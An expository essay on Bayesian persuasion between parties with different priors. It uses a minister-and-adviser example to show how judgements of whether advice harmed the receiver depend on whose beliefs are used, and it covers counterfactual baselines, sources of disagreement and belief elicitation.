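# Judging whether persuasion harmed someone who started from different beliefs

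## Why the answer depends on whose beliefs are used

Bayesian persuasion is the study, mostly by economists, of how a sender can change a receiver's decision by choosing what evidence the receiver sees. The sender might be a lobbyist, a drug company or an AI system that people consult for advice. In the standard model, the sender cannot pay the receiver or falsify the evidence, and the receiver draws the correct inferences from it. Most of the theory concerns how much the sender can gain. Whether the receiver ends up worse off has been studied less. If the two started with different probabilities for the same facts, the answer can depend on whose probabilities are used, even when both calculations are arithmetically correct.

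This difficulty does not arise in the model's best-known example. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly to a judge. Both think the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so without evidence she acquits. The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. On average, this neither harms nor helps her. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants, wrongly convicts 30 innocent ones and acquits the other 40, so she is again right in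 70. The prosecutor and the judge would agree on this result because both would calculate it from the same starting probability.

### The minister and the adviser

Suppose a minister and her adviser start with different beliefs about a project that she must approve or reject. Her payoff is +1 if she approves a good project, −1 if she approves a bad one, and 0 if she rejects either. Her prior, meaning the probability she gives to "good" before she sees any evidence, is 0.4. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so her expected payoff from approval is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. Rejection gives her 0, so it is her default action, the one she takes without advice. The adviser's prior is only 0.1, but the adviser still wants the project approved, as a consultant on a success fee might.

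The adviser commissions a report. If the project is good, the report is certain to be favourable. If it is bad, the report is favourable with probability x, the false-favourable rate. These two probabilities define the signal. A signal, which economists also call an experiment, specifies how likely each possible report is in each state of the world, here "good" or "bad". The minister and the adviser both know x. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes such a signal as "commonly understood", because if the two knew for certain whether the project was good, they would agree on the chance of each report. They disagree only about how likely the project is to be good.

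Set x at 1/2 and suppose the report comes back favourable. Bayes' rule gives the minister's posterior, her probability after the evidence. It takes the probability that the project is good and the report favourable, and divides by the total probability of a favourable report:

P(good | favourable) = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.571

Approval is now worth 0.571 − 0.429 = +0.143 to her, so she approves. If the report is unfavourable, the project must be bad, and she rejects it, as she would have done anyway.

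The adviser can run the same rule from a prior of 0.1 and arrives somewhere else.

| | With the minister's prior | With the adviser's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the project is good | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a favourable report | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Posterior after a favourable report | 0.571 | 0.182 |
| Minister's expected payoff from approving at that point | +0.143 | −0.636 |
| Her expected gain from having the advice at all | +0.10 | −0.35 |

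Both parties learned the same amount from the favourable report, which doubled each one's odds, taking the minister from 2:3 to 4:3 and the adviser from 1:9 to 2:9. The minister's odds were six times the adviser's both before and after the report. Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, given the two priors, anyone can compute one party's posterior from the other's without knowing which experiment produced it. A more reliable report would move both parties further, but the minister's odds would still be six times the adviser's unless the report made them certain.

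### The gain from advice

The last row of the table comes from a comparison of the minister's position with the report and without it, one state at a time. If the project is good, the report leads her to approve where she would have rejected, and she is 1 better off. If the project is bad, she approves with probability x and loses 1 when she does, so on average she is x worse off. An assessor who gives probability q to "good" (the evaluation belief) weighs the two changes and gets the gain from advice:

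G(q) = q − (1 − q)x

With x = 1/2, the expected gain is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.10 at the minister's prior and 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 at the adviser's. The break-even belief is q = x / (1 + x), which here is 1/3. Anyone who thinks the project has a better than one-in-three chance of being good must conclude that the minister gained in expectation, and anyone who thinks the chance is lower must conclude that she lost. The formula assumes that a favourable report is strong enough to change her decision. Her posterior reaches one half only if x is at most 2/3. If x is higher, she would reject the project regardless of the report, and the gain would be zero for every q.

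The same construction works for any number of states, reports and actions:

G(q) = Σ q(θ) Δ(θ), with Δ(θ) = Σ π(s|θ) u(a(s), θ) − u(a₀, θ)

The first sum runs over the states θ and the second over the reports s. Here π(s|θ) is the chance of report s in state θ, a(s) is what the receiver does after that report, a₀ is her default action and u is her payoff. So Δ(θ) is the expected change in her payoff if θ is the true state, and G averages those changes using the assessor's probabilities. *Persuasion and Welfare* (Doval and Smolin, 2021) uses the same two steps for a population made up of different types. It lists how each type fares under an information policy, then takes a weighted average of the list. It calls this average "ex ante welfare" only when the weights are the actual frequencies of the types, and "average welfare" when they are anything else.

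G is linear in q because q does not appear in Δ. The minister acts on her own prior and the report, so an assessor's beliefs do not affect what she does. With two states, the graph of G is a straight line from −x at q = 0 to +1 at q = 1, and it crosses zero exactly once. The minister and the adviser can agree on every Δ(θ), since these depend only on the payoffs, the reliability of the report and her conduct. For example, they can agree that the advice is worth +1 to her in one state and −1/2 in the other, yet disagree about whether it was good for her because they use different values of q. Further study of the report's error rate would not resolve this disagreement.

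Savage's theory of expected utility, the foundation most economists work from, derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why the profession had accepted the utilities as personal but not the probabilities. An assessor who respects the minister's payoffs but corrects her probabilities makes the same distinction. Alonso and Câmara show that a person with one prior behaves exactly like a person with another prior whose payoffs in each state have been multiplied by the ratio of the two. Assessing the minister by the adviser's 0.1 is therefore equivalent to keeping her 0.4 and declaring that a good project is worth only 0.25 to her while a bad one costs her 1.5 (0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 1/2 × 1.5 = −0.35). Few assessors would feel entitled to rewrite her payoffs like that. The equivalence is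 only formal, since Alonso and Câmara say that the transformed payoffs are often hard to interpret or defend on economic grounds, and a probability can be checked against evidence in a way that a preference cannot. Still, an assessor who replaces her prior should give a reason for doing so.

### Why the puzzle is absent when priors are shared

Most economic theory avoids this problem by assuming a common prior, which means that everyone starts with the same probabilities and updates them on whatever information they have. Suppose the minister and the adviser had both begun at 0.4, and the adviser had then read a discouraging survey and dropped to 0.1. On learning the adviser's number, the minister should infer that there is bad evidence she has not seen, and revise downwards. In the running case there is no survey. The two have read the same files and know each other's numbers, but they still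 disagree. Alonso and Câmara, following Robert Aumann's 1976 work on agreeing to disagree, hold that rational people who disagree openly in this way must have started from different priors.

Scholars disagree about whether rational people with the same information can hold different beliefs. Aumann and others hold that they should not, while Morris and others do not find the argument compelling (Hanson 2006). Hanson leans toward the first view, arguing that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. If this is right, a case like the minister's suggests an unresolved disagreement about the origins of two people's opinions. That doesn't supply a number that would settle the disagreement, and an assessor who arrives after the decision still has to choose a value for q.

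When both parties share a prior, there is only one set of beliefs with which to calculate the gain. If both start at 0.4, the gain is +0.10. If both start at 0.1, a favourable report raises the minister's belief only to 0.182, so she rejects and the gain is zero. She loses in neither case because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) puts the classical result, a receiver can always ignore the signal and take her default action. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) point out in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* that this guarantee depends on whoever acts choosing what is best by the evaluator's own beliefs. The figure of −0.35 requires two people, one who acts from a prior of 0.4 and another who evaluates the action from a prior of 0.1.

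Advice can be useless to the receiver even when she and the sender share a prior. The judge gained nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which uses the sender-receiver model to put a lower bound on how well a receiver does, describes a class of similar cases. When the separate facts at issue are statistically independent, a scheme that is best for the sender leaves the receiver no better off than she would have been without advice. The receiver never ends up worse off in these results, but when priors differ, an outside assessor may find that the advice harmed her.

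### Harm, wrong and social loss

A complaint about persuasion usually conflates three claims, that the receiver is worse off, that the sender treated her badly, and that the decision was bad for everyone concerned. G(q) bears on the first claim, but it needs careful interpretation. *What it means for an event to harm* states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person in some respect if she would have been better off in that respect had the event not occurred. Read strictly, this makes harm depend on how things turned out. The report harmed the minister if the project was bad and the report favourable, because she then has −1 where she would have had 0. It benefited her if the project was good and the report favourable, and it made no difference if the report was unfavourable. She put the chance of the harmful combination at 0.30, and the adviser put it at 0.45.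 The figure of −0.35 describes the prospect she faced when the adviser handed over the report, and is not her payoff in any outcome.

Philosophers disagree about whether a bad prospect is already a harm. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that it can be both a harm and a wrong, at least where someone intentionally imposes the risk on people who have not consented. The minister fits that description badly, because she knew x, read the report and chose to approve. An assessor who rejects Placani's view can still use G(q), but should read a negative value as "a bad bet for her" and keep the word "harm" for the loss itself. Below, a negative G counts as a harm in expectation, which leaves open whether a bad prospect is itself a harm.

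Whether the adviser wronged her is a separate question from whether she was harmed. Rabenberg, in *Harm*, accepts the philosopher Ben Bradley's requirement that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong. A persuader can also wrong someone whom the persuasion benefits. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a persuader, Anna, who sincerely believes her thesis and argues for it using only true premises. She deliberately leaves out another true fact that her listener, Bob, would count against the thesis, because she thinks it would mislead him. Bob has no compelling reason to expect this omission. Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob even if her conclusion is correct, because he did not agree to have his evidence selected for him and because she bypasses his own judgement of what matters.

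If a ministry adviser who is sure that the project is good keeps quiet about a cost overrun on a similar one, and the minister approves the project and it succeeds, she is better off by 1. On Breakey's account, she still has a grievance. The adviser in the running case is nearly the reverse. That adviser hides nothing about how the report works, so the charge of suppressing evidence fails, but does not believe in the project either, so Breakey's definition, which requires a sincere thesis, does not cover the case. Breakey adds that conduct outside his definition may be wrong for other reasons. None of this changes G(q), so an assessor who is indignant at the adviser's motives should not let indignation replace a calculation of the minister's payoff.

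Advice can also harm people who neither gave nor received it. Suppose that approving the project, whether it is good or bad, lowers nearby residents' payoff by 0.2, in the same units as the minister's. Under the minister's prior, a favourable report has a probability of 0.70, so the advice lowers the residents' expected payoff by 0.14 while raising hers by 0.10. The group as a whole is worse off by 0.04, even though no one disputes the probabilities.

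Doval and Smolin give a fuller example, in which an online marketplace tells a seller what kind of consumer it is facing. In the example, 60 percent of consumers tend to value the product little and 40 percent tend to value it highly. If the seller learns nothing, the expected surplus of a consumer is 0.2 for the first kind and 0.6 for the second. If the seller learns the consumer's kind exactly, the surplus of the first kind rises to 0.6 and that of the second falls to zero. The average across all consumers stays at 0.36, while the seller's expected revenue per consumer rises from 1.12 to 1.32. The seller, who receives the information, gains, but 40 percent of consumers lose their entire surplus. A receiver's gain therefore does not show whether society gained, and a social loss does not show that the receiver was harmed.

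### What the theory of persuasion leaves open

The literature on persuasion between people with different priors has not settled how to measure the receiver's gain or loss. Its central model, by Alonso and Câmara, addresses when a sender benefits from running an experiment and which experiment the sender will choose. Their main finding is that disagreement is itself a reason to persuade. If the receiver's action equals the expected value of the state and there are at least three possible states, a sender whose payoff depends on that action can gain from an experiment for almost every pair of priors.

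In one example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new policy whose benefit θ may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat's payoff from effort a is θa − a²/2, so his effort equals the benefit he expects, which is initially 1.7. The politician arranges a pilot test that reveals only whether θ is 1.5. If it is, effort falls to 1.5; if it is not, effort rises to about 1.83. The politician sees a 90 percent chance that θ is not 1.5, and so expects average effort of 1.8. The bureaucrat puts that chance at 60 percent and expects his effort to average 1.7, as before. The politician therefore expects to gain from the test, despite already considering the bureaucrat too optimistic.

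The general formula shows whether the bureaucrat gained, using numbers already in the example. The test changes his payoff by −0.102 if θ is 1, by +0.020 if θ is 1.5 and by +0.031 if θ is 2. On average, that is a gain of 0.013 under his own prior but a loss of 0.083 under the politician's. The minister's predicament therefore does not depend on contrived payoffs, since it also occurs in the model's introductory example.

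Alonso and Câmara do not say which figure is right. Their analysis is "primarily positive", meaning that it describes what people will do without judging whether the result is good, and they remain "agnostic as to the true distribution of the state". They can predict the sender's choice without knowing that distribution, because the sender uses the sender's own prior to maximise and the receiver's prior to anticipate her response. Judging the receiver's welfare requires a further principle. This might name a belief to evaluate with, such as her prior, the adviser's or some average of the two. Other principles avoid naming one. Under the belief-neutral criterion, a verdict must hold under every reasonable belief. Under the no-betting Pareto test, the parties must all approve of the change, and there must also be a single shared belief that could make all of them want it. The choice of principle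 matters a good deal for the minister, because the break-even belief of 1/3 lies between the two priors.

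## Establishing the alternative, the stakes and the source of the disagreement

The break-even belief of 1/3 rests on three assumptions: the minister would have rejected the project without the report, her loss from a bad project equals her gain from a good one, and she and the adviser differ only in their priors. The running case stipulates all three. In a real dispute, an assessor should find out whether they hold before choosing an evaluation belief, because a mistake about any of them can change the verdict as much as a change in q can.

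### What would have happened otherwise

G(q) compares the report with silence. Alonso and Câmara likewise define the sender's benefit relative to leaving the receiver uninformed. This comparison is natural if the adviser could have stayed silent. But the adviser might instead have told the minister everything, or the minister might have hired someone else.

Take full disclosure, under which she would have learned for certain whether the project was good. She would then approve a good project and reject a bad one, for an expected payoff of q. With the report her expected payoff is q − (1 − q)x, so the report leaves her short by

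(1 − q)x

With x at 1/2, the shortfall is 0.30 under the minister's prior and 0.45 under the adviser's. The minister and the adviser still disagree about its size, but both consider it a loss, and so must anyone else who thinks there is some chance that the project is bad.

The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Someone who knows the true state takes whichever action pays her most in that state. A less informative report can at best lead her to an equally good action, so for every state θ

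Σ π(s|θ) u(a(s), θ) ≤ maxₐ u(a, θ)

The left side minus the right is zero or negative in each state, and no choice of weights can turn an average of such numbers positive. In Alonso and Câmara's example of the politician and the bureaucrat, full disclosure would let the bureaucrat match his effort exactly to the policy's benefit θ. Compared with that, the politician's partial test costs him 0.347 if θ is 1, 0.014 if θ is 2, and nothing if θ is 1.5. The average shortfall is 0.042 under his own prior and 0.296 under the politician's. So the same test that he would count as a small gain over no test at all is a loss against full disclosure by anybody's reckoning. (The politician had good reason to avoid full disclosure, expecting it to bring his average effort down from 1.7 to 1.1.)

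Almost every adviser fails the baseline of full disclosure. By that standard, a weather forecaster who is occasionally wrong has harmed everyone who relied on the forecast. The comparison is fair only if the adviser owed the receiver the facts and either knew them or could have learned them with reasonable effort.

An assessor cannot tell from the signal whether the adviser knew the truth. Alonso and Câmara note that their model fits both a sender who commits to a reporting rule before learning the truth and a sender who chooses what to find out and must then disclose all of it. An adviser who issued a false favourable report under the reporting rule knew that the project was bad, whereas an adviser who ran a crude test and passed on the whole result did not. The minister's decisions and G(q) are identical in the two cases, but the available alternatives may differ. The adviser who knew could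 clearly have disclosed everything, while the alternative for the adviser with the crude test depends on whether a better test existed and what it cost. Suppose the crude test was free and a perfect one would have cost the minister 0.35, in the units of her payoff. The shortfall becomes (1 − q)x − 0.35, which is −0.05 under her prior and +0.10 under the adviser's. The crude test is then the better choice under her prior and the worse one under the adviser's, so the assessment again depends on whose beliefs are used.

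Whether the adviser owed disclosure is a matter of law, contract or ethics, and doesn't depend on q. A consultant whom the ministry pays to assess the project plausibly owes the minister all the findings, while a company lobbying for the contract may owe her only honesty in what it chooses to present. If nobody owed her the missing facts, an assessor can still record the shortfall as a measure of what better information would have been worth, but has no good reason to call it a harm.

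The remaining possibility is that she would have gone to another adviser. The table compares the actual report, with x at 1/2, to silence, full disclosure and two other reports she might have bought instead.

| What the report replaced | Gain relative to it | Minister's prior (0.4) | Adviser's prior (0.1) | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | q − (1 − q)/2 | +0.10 | −0.35 | 1/3 |
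| A stricter report, wrongly favourable one time in four | −(1 − q)/4 | −0.15 | −0.225 | none below 1 |
| A cautious report, never wrongly favourable, that misses one good project in five | 0.7q − 0.5 | −0.22 | −0.43 | 5/7 |
| Full disclosure | −(1 − q)/2 | −0.30 | −0.45 | none below 1 |

The stricter report is at least as good as the actual one in both states, so that comparison doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, as with full disclosure. Beliefs still matter in principle when the actual report is compared with the cautious one, and someone who put the project's chances at 0.8 would prefer the report the minister got. But the minister and the adviser both put the chances well below the 5/7 cutoff, so an assessor who can show that she would otherwise have hired the cautious consultant doesn't need to choose between their priors. Showing that she could have hired the consultant isn't enough.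 The assessor needs evidence that she would have, such as a tender already out or a settled habit of seeking second opinions.

### What the minister stood to gain or lose

An assessor also needs to know the minister's payoffs, but usually sees only her choices. From choices alone, an assessor cannot separate what a person believes from what she has at stake. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a man paralysed by a neurological disease who may recover within the year. An observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks recovery is. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must think the probability of recovery is 0.90. But she may well value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If it would then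 be worth three times as much to her, the same indifference implies that she thinks the probability is 0.75.

The cause is the equivalence between priors and payoffs that Alonso and Câmara describe. A minister with a prior of 0.4 and payoffs of +1 and −1 makes the same choices as one with a prior of 0.1 and payoffs of +4 and −2/3. The first has even stakes and thinks the project has a fair chance, while the second thinks it will probably fail but values success highly. Both reject it without advice and approve it after a favourable report. We could not tell them apart by watching them choose among projects with the same two states, however many choices we saw.

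How much this matters depends on which belief the assessor means to use. At each minister's own prior, the gain from advice is +0.10, because 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1/2 × 2/3 gives the same answer as 0.4 − 0.3. An assessor who judges by the receiver's prior therefore doesn't need to know which of the two she is. Evaluate at the adviser's 0.1, though, and the minister with even stakes has lost 0.35, while the one who prizes success has still gained 0.10, since 0.1 was her belief all along. The problem is serious exactly when the assessor wants to replace her belief with another. (The full-disclosure result survives it, since multiplying a state's payoffs by a positive number does not change which action is best in that state.)

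Economists usually deal with the problem by assuming that payoffs do not depend on the state. According to Tsakas, Savage admitted in correspondence with Aumann that the difficulty was serious and chose to accept it until somebody found something better. In the minister's case, this means assuming that a given sum of money or amount of prestige matters as much to her after a failure as after a success. That is doubtful for anyone whose career depends on the result.

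Tsakas proposes asking about something else, a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the state is given. Suppose the paralysed man enters a drug trial and his wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of receiving the drug. If he recovers, she will not care whether the drug or the placebo came first, and likewise if he doesn't. Bets on which one he received, settled separately for each outcome, are therefore free of the confusion. Say she answers that he probably had the drug if he recovers (0.6) and probably did not if he stays paralysed (0.4). Her two answers must average out to the known 50 percent, which requires her to put recovery at 0.5 overall. Bayes' rule then gives her probability of recovery on the placebo, the belief she would have held had there been no trial:

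0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4

The method replaces the hard-to-defend assumption that she values money equally in both outcomes with a more defensible one, that she does not care about the drug as such. A similar method might work for the minister if a coin toss decided which of two contractors built the project, provided she cared only about how it turned out. Other methods need more data. *Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Priors* recovers a decision maker's preferences from how decisions vary across cases with different priors, which would suit a minister with many past approvals better than one with a single controversial project. Most assessors will end up combining her choices with what she wrote about costs and benefits at the time, and should then check whether a plausible error in the stakes would change the verdict.

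Advice can also change what the receiver wants. Suppose the adviser supplies the report and also persuades the minister that failure would hardly matter, so that a bad project now lowers her payoff by 0.1 instead of 1. At an evaluation belief of 0.1, the advice lowered her expected payoff by 0.35 under her old stakes and raised it by 0.055 under her new ones. If an assessor always used the new stakes, an adviser could turn almost any bad advice into a benefit by persuading the receiver not to mind the consequences. This is a strong reason to start from the payoffs she had before the advice.

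It is not decisive in every case. Sometimes an apparent change of goals is the discovery of a fact, such as that the ministry can recover most of its money from a failed project. That fact belongs among the states, with a probability attached, and her payoffs have not changed. If her goals really have changed, the assessor should compute the gain under both the old goals and the new ones. If the signs agree, the change doesn't affect the verdict. If they disagree, the assessor has a second dispute in addition to the one about beliefs, and no choice of q will resolve it.

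### Where the disagreement came from

Two people may give different probabilities for the same fact because they started from different priors, because they have seen different evidence, or because one of them has updated badly. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) use this division to study financial speculation in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. With advice, people may also disagree because somebody misdescribed the evidence and the minister reasoned correctly from a false value of x.

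Disagreement that comes from different information has the clearest remedy. Suppose the adviser's pessimism comes partly from a survey the minister has never seen, and she would agree that its findings are twice as likely if the project is bad as if it is good. Had she read it, her odds would have fallen from 2:3 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25. That is below the break-even belief of 1/3, and her own expected gain from relying on the report becomes 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125. She would not have relied on the report, since a favourable one would have brought her only to 0.4. The survey explains only part of the gap, because the adviser at 0.1 is still much more pessimistic than she would have been, but it is enough to reverse the verdict she would give on her own behalf.

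Replacing her 0.4 with 0.25 does not override her judgement, because she would have made the change herself. The same is not true of a prior. If she has read everything the adviser has read and still says 0.4, the adviser's 0.1 contains no information about the project that she hasn't already taken into account.

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) supplies the theory behind this distinction. It proves that two people with the same prior cannot hold different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The proof uses the narrowest event that contains the true state and is common knowledge between the two. This event divides into pieces, one for each thing the first person might have observed. Her posterior is the same on every piece, so the probability given the whole event,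 which is an average over the pieces, must equal her posterior. The same reasoning shows that the other person's posterior equals this probability, so the two posteriors are equal.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin. Two people start out considering every possible bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees a head puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees a tail puts it at 1/3. Once they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses and someone who saw one head in four would also announce 2/3 and 1/3, so neither could tell how much evidence the other had. Each may at first give more weight to their own observations, but the theorem implies that they will still end up agreeing if they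 keep announcing revised numbers.

Two people who share a prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and each knows both figures, but they can go on differing because one is unsure whether the other knows. A minister and an adviser who have read each other's estimates in separate memos could be in that position. If they have told each other their estimates face to face, and trust each other, then according to Aumann the estimates are common knowledge. If they still disagree after such a meeting, that is good evidence that they do not share a prior, or that at least one suspects the other of reasoning badly.

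It is hard to say which of these it is. The economist John Harsanyi held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". But he did not find this conclusive, because they may credit each other with systematic biases. Morris disagrees with Harsanyi. An assessor does not have to settle the debate. Aumann observed that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, but not if the differences are "innate". Both camps can accept that the minister should have the survey, but they disagree about what to do with any differences that remain after everyone has read everything.

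An assessor who infers the source of the disagreement from the adviser's conduct can be misled. Alonso and Câmara mention receivers who fail to realise that the sender already had private information when choosing what to investigate. A sender who notices this will choose the same experiment as someone with an openly different prior. The record would show a minister at 0.4, an adviser at 0.1 and no sign of private information, although the adviser's figure came from evidence. So the assessor has to ask what the adviser had read and when.

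Errors in updating call for a different response. Brunnermeier and colleagues regard them as a main source of differing beliefs, and mention overconfident investors who exaggerate the precision of noisy signals and so react too strongly. They argue that where beliefs are distorted in this way, a planner should ideally judge welfare by the objective probabilities, but the planner cannot observe them. They also show how one might diagnose distortion without observing them. Many people invest heavily in their own employer's shares. Diversification cannot explain this, because it would mean buying something else, and superior information is unlikely to explain it, because these investors tend to lose money, which leaves distorted belief as the explanation. The argument needs a run of similar decisions, so an assessor could apply it to a minister who approves every project of a certain kind and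 regularly regrets it, but hardly to one who has approved a single project.

An error in handling the report is easier to correct than a doubtful prior. Bayes' rule shows what the minister should have concluded from her own prior of 0.4, without anyone having to say that 0.4 was mistaken. It therefore makes sense to start by pooling the information, establishing the true x and redoing the arithmetic. Only the disagreement that remains after that is about priors.

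### Checking the odds

There is a quick test for whether anything other than priors is at work. It uses the first proposition of Alonso and Câmara, which links the two parties' posteriors. Write p for a prior and b for a posterior, with S and R for sender and receiver:

b_R(θ) = b_S(θ) r(θ) / Σ b_S(θ′) r(θ′), with r(θ) = p_R(θ) / p_S(θ)

Dividing this expression for one state by the same expression for another cancels the sum in the denominator. The receiver's odds equal the sender's odds multiplied by a number that depends only on the two priors. In the running case, this number is 6 both before and after the report.

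Suppose that after the favourable report the minister announces a probability of 0.8, while the adviser moves to 0.182, as Bayes' rule requires. The minister's odds are now 4:1 and the adviser's are 2:9, so the ratio between them is 18, three times what it was before the report. The ratio tripled because the minister's odds rose sixfold, when a favourable report with x at 1/2 should only have doubled them.

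The obvious explanation is that she treated the report as grounds for multiplying her odds by six, when it justified only doubling them, but an assessor should rule out other explanations before concluding this. She would also have reached 0.8, reasoning correctly, if the adviser had told her that x was 1/6. Or she may have seen other evidence that the adviser had not, three times as likely if the project is good as if it is bad. Or her prior may not have been 0.4. This last possibility is easy to test, because she would have needed a prior of 2/3 to reach 0.8 by correctly doubling her odds, and with that prior and even stakes she would not have been planning to reject the project.

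The check requires only four probabilities, not x, so an assessor can apply it even when nobody can now reconstruct how reliable the report was. But to find out which of the two parties went wrong, the assessor has to know x and compare each person's change in odds with the factor of 1/x that a favourable report justifies.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the adviser's own contractor had told both of them that x was 1/6 when it was really 1/2, the minister would end at 0.8 and the adviser at 0.4. The ratio would still be 6, although both had been misled. The proposition assumes only that the two agree about the reliability of the evidence, not that they are right. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) drop that assumption and let people differ over how informative a signal is. If the minister trusted the testing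 firm less than the adviser did, the ratio would change without the minister having made any mistake. The check also requires that neither party began at 0 or 1, and it doesn't work after an unfavourable report in the running case, because that report takes both parties to zero.

Small departures from 6 mean very little because rounding can cause them, but ordinary rounding cannot produce a ratio of 18. If both parties round their posteriors to the nearest five points, giving 0.55 and 0.20, the ratio drops to 4.9. The ratio is most sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 or 1. Moving the adviser's prior from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, lowers the starting ratio from 6 to 3.8.

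The over-reading made no difference to the minister's welfare here, because the gain from advice depends on what she does and she would have approved at 0.571 as well as at 0.8. It would have mattered with a less informative report. If x were 0.8, a favourable report should raise her belief only to 0.455, and she should reject. If she over-reads it threefold, she reaches 0.714 and approves, so the gain from advice at her own prior is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. A receiver who updates correctly cannot lose by her own prior, so the over-reading explains this loss without any disagreement with the adviser.

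### Recording beliefs before the advice arrives

All of this needs a record of what each party believed beforehand. The most careful way to get one is a proper scoring rule, which pays people according to the probability they state and what then happens, in such a way that they expect to earn most by stating what they believe. In the quadratic version, someone who states r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the project is good and 1 − r² if it is bad. For a person who believes p, the expected payment is

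p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

The expected payment has slope 2(p − r) in r, so it is highest at r = p, and misstating p lowers it by (p − r)². The minister expects 0.76 if she states her true belief of 0.4, and 0.75 if she states 0.5. The binarized scoring rule instead uses these amounts as the chances of winning a fixed prize, so people who dislike risk have no reason to misstate their beliefs.

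The incentive is weak where an assessor needs precision. Stating 1/3 instead of 0.4 would move the minister from a gain to the break-even point, but would lower her chance of winning by less than half a percentage point. A scoring rule also doesn't prevent confusion between beliefs and stakes. Tsakas points out that nearly all elicitation methods recover the belief a person would have if her payoffs did not depend on the state. If the prize would be worth one and a half times as much to the minister after a success as after a failure, her best answer is 0.5, not 0.4. The odds check is more robust than her individual answers because the factor of 1.5 inflates her stated odds both before and after the report, so their ratio stays constant.

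If a project is rejected, nobody may ever learn whether it would have been good, so a bet on its quality might never be settled. The parties can instead bet on whether the report will be favourable, which everyone will soon know. The minister should expect a favourable report with probability 0.70 and the adviser with probability 0.55. An assessor who knows x can calculate the minister's prior from her answer as (0.70 − x)/(1 − x), which is 0.4 when x is 1/2. At that value of x, the calculation doubles any error in her answer, so it works better as a cross-check on a direct question than as a replacement for one. If she says the project has a 0.4 chance of being good but expects a favourable report with probability 0.9, she has misunderstood either the question or the report.

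In practice, these rules elicit truthful answers less reliably than the theory suggests. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on students in Pittsburgh. The students stated the chance that a randomly selected urn was the red one, and could win $8. The experimenters had already told them the chance, so a truthful answer required no judgement. When the students could see exactly how each answer changed their odds of winning, many gave false answers, which tended toward 50 percent. When the experimenters withheld these odds, false answers were much rarer and showed no systematic bias. In another version, the students learned the incentives gradually through feedback after each round, and their answers got worse as they learned. Their 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, reports an error rate above 40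 percent under full information, with only 15 percent of participants consistently truthful. A later reanalysis of the data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the tendency toward 50 percent.

Someone who believes 0.8 and states 0.7 loses one percentage point on average. The students' temptation to do this is understandable, because they give up only five points if the urn is red and gain fifteen if it is blue. The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition and, when they withheld the numbers, found as the original had that men were more overconfident than women. When they displayed the numbers, the difference vanished.

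A pull toward the centre would make the disagreement between the minister and the adviser look smaller than it is. True priors of 0.4 and 0.1 might be reported as 0.45 and 0.20, which nearly halves the ratio of their odds. It could also reverse a verdict. If the minister's prior was really 0.3 but she stated 0.35, she would appear to have gained from advice that she should have expected to leave her worse off. It seems better to tell people that honesty gives them the best chance of the prize, and not to show them the payment table. Simply asking people what they believe may work nearly as well. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that incentive schemes required considerably more mental effort from online participants than simple introspection did.

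However the assessor asks, the record should be dated before the advice. It should include the two probabilities, what the minister plans to do if she hears nothing more, how good and bad outcomes compare for her, what each party has read, and what each understands x to be. An AI adviser may not have a stable prior to record.

Recollection is an unreliable guide to what someone believed beforehand. Because of hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, and a minister facing an inquiry also has a stake in what she remembers. If the project failed and she now recalls having given it a 0.3 chance of success, the advice will look like a bad bet for her from the start, with an expected loss of 0.05. Her actual prior was 0.4, which gives an expected gain of 0.10.

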